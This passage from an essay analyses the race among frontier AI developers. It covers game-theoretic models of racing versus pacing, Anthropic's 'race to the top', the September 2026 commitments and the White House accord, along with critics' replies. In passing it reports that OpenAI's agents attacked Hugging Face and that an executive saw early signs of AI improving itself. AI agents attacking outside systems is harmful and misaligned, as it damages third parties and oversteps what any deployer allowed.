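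Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, when there are more than a critical number of companies, the companies race to build AI with human-level general abilities even though they can expect to be worse off if they achieve it.

### When restraint can spread

In Gan's model, developers can't react to one another once they have chosen. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies change speed at any time. Safety, which includes alignment research and society's preparedness, improves at a steady rate *g*, which is less than the companies' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading company's capabilities get ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. "Racing" means always going at top speed, and "pacing"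 means keeping level with safety.

Let *α* be the rate at which a company's profits grow with its own capability, *β* the rate at which they shrink as its rival's capability grows, and *λ* the effective risk of disaster from racing. An outcome is stable if neither company would gain by changing only its own strategy.

| Risk of disaster | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| *λ* below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
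| *λ* between that and (1 − *g*)*α* | Both racing and pacing |
| *λ* above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not racing |

In one of their examples, *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *λ* = 0.9. The cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, so both outcomes are stable. If the companies start level, each gets 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace and 0.34 if both race. Both would prefer the first outcome, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. Against a rival that always races, a company with a small lead gets 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races.

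In this example, the company loses only about 1.5 percent by slowing down and would gain much more than that if its rival slowed down in response. Restraint can therefore change the whole industry if it persuades rivals that others will hold back too. In Gan's model, however, a developer can't change anyone's beliefs by holding back.

Secrecy makes such persuasion harder. If a company learns about its rival's new models only after four months, the rival can race undetected for that long. With *g* = 0.5, the rival gains a lead equal to two months of development at top speed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for independent evaluators who work inside a developer and track its unreleased models.

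The result depends on a disaster ruining both companies. If a terrorist used one developer's model to kill thousands of people, the other developers might stay in business, so fear of such an attack would restrain them much less.

### How good practice might spread

Neither model includes a way for one developer to make caution more attractive to the others, which is what Anthropic claims to do through its race to the top. Amodei's main example is job candidates telling rival companies why they chose Anthropic, which he says works "almost without fail". He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic also publishes safety methods that rivals can adopt and risk analyses that help the public oversee the whole industry.

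These effects could be large. Suppose a developer with 20 percent of all AI use adopts a practice that halves accidents. The practice prevents 10 percent of the industry's accidents if nobody copies it, and 40 percent if rivals with another 60 percent of use do. In the second case, the developers that still refuse would account for a fifth of use and a third of the remaining accidents.

The evidence from recruits is weaker than it sounds. Zvi Mowshowitz notes on thezvi that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic values, so the companies they turn down may misjudge what candidates care about. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

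The record is mixed. Eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and in October Google limited access to Gemini 4 Argon, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos in April. But when Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT anyway.

### The commitments of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

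- Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The other two steps need coordination, and some forms of it would need government support for legal reasons. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that rivals who agree to hold back their products may face antitrust scrutiny, and that fear of this scrutiny alone could deter them. A company that slows down by itself avoids the problem, which makes leading by example more valuable.

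*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts the quick responses to the essay. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared. Altman agreed early that afternoon. That evening, Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct. Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

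On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it requires internal controls on models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It doesn't require companies to publish audit results, and it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

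In 17 days, outside scrutiny went from one developer's commitment to a promise by most leading American companies. The race to the top predicts this, but rivals had other reasons to act. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter in favour of pacing. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry thought the letter had led directly to the training pauses Anthropic and OpenAI announced in August. Midterm elections were also less than two months away, and Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Under this pressure, companies might have made similar promises even without Anthropic's lead.

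Developers' later actions are more informative than what they signed. Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in, but thezvi reports that neither gives them an employee's full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Google kept releasing new Gemini 4 models that autumn. Google executive Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). When Anthropic announced its training delay in November, Altman and Brockman responded within hours, UA.News reports. They proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, which is not the same as delaying a model of their own.

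Rivals therefore copied outside scrutiny much more readily than they copied delay. In Gan's model, if audits led all three developers to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing, they would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would then fall only from 75 to 54 percent. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on capability research, it would be 4 percent.

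Others rejected a slowdown. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, argued that it would let America's adversaries catch up. He dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said if they didn't, their proposals were probably just a bid for regulatory capture. Anthropic's delay in November partly answers him, though six weeks is short. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that the plan relies on regulators nobody has made trustworthy, and that it would let the biggest companies write the rules and keep others out.

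Berkowitz saw no similar change in attitude in China. No Chinese developer signed the accord, and neither did Mistral. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. He also said in November that only a law could ensure wide compliance, so even the main advocate of the race to the top doesn't expect it to reach every developer.

### Speeding up the race

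Anthropic builds frontier models partly so that other companies will copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that this also pushes them to build more capable models. He thinks even Anthropic's own standards are far too low, so spreading them doesn't make up for speeding up the capabilities race.

Amodei writes that Anthropic can do more to raise rivals' safety standards if it leads, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says the race to the top still works for a company that isn't in front, though it is less effective, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to try to lead. Amodei answers that Anthropic's record, including its commercial sacrifices, supports the strategy as a whole. Those sacrifices are some evidence of sincerity, but they don't show that the industry is safer. Amodei's own standard is whether total risk is lower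 than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist, and nobody can observe that alternative.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much one developer's good example would have to reduce risk. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing developers and 75 percent with three, which means cumulative hazard, −ln(1 − *P*), rises from about 0.76 to 1.39. A third developer would therefore have to cut the whole industry's hazard by about 45 percent to offset the risk added by its own entry. Publishing better safety methods might not be enough, because developers in the model race harder when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels roughly 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

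This calculation assumes that the industry would have had one fewer developer without Anthropic. But Anthropic's founders might have stayed at OpenAI and helped it move faster, or investors might have funded another rival. If competition would have been just as intense anyway, Anthropic's good example would have made the industry safer even if it influenced other developers only weakly.
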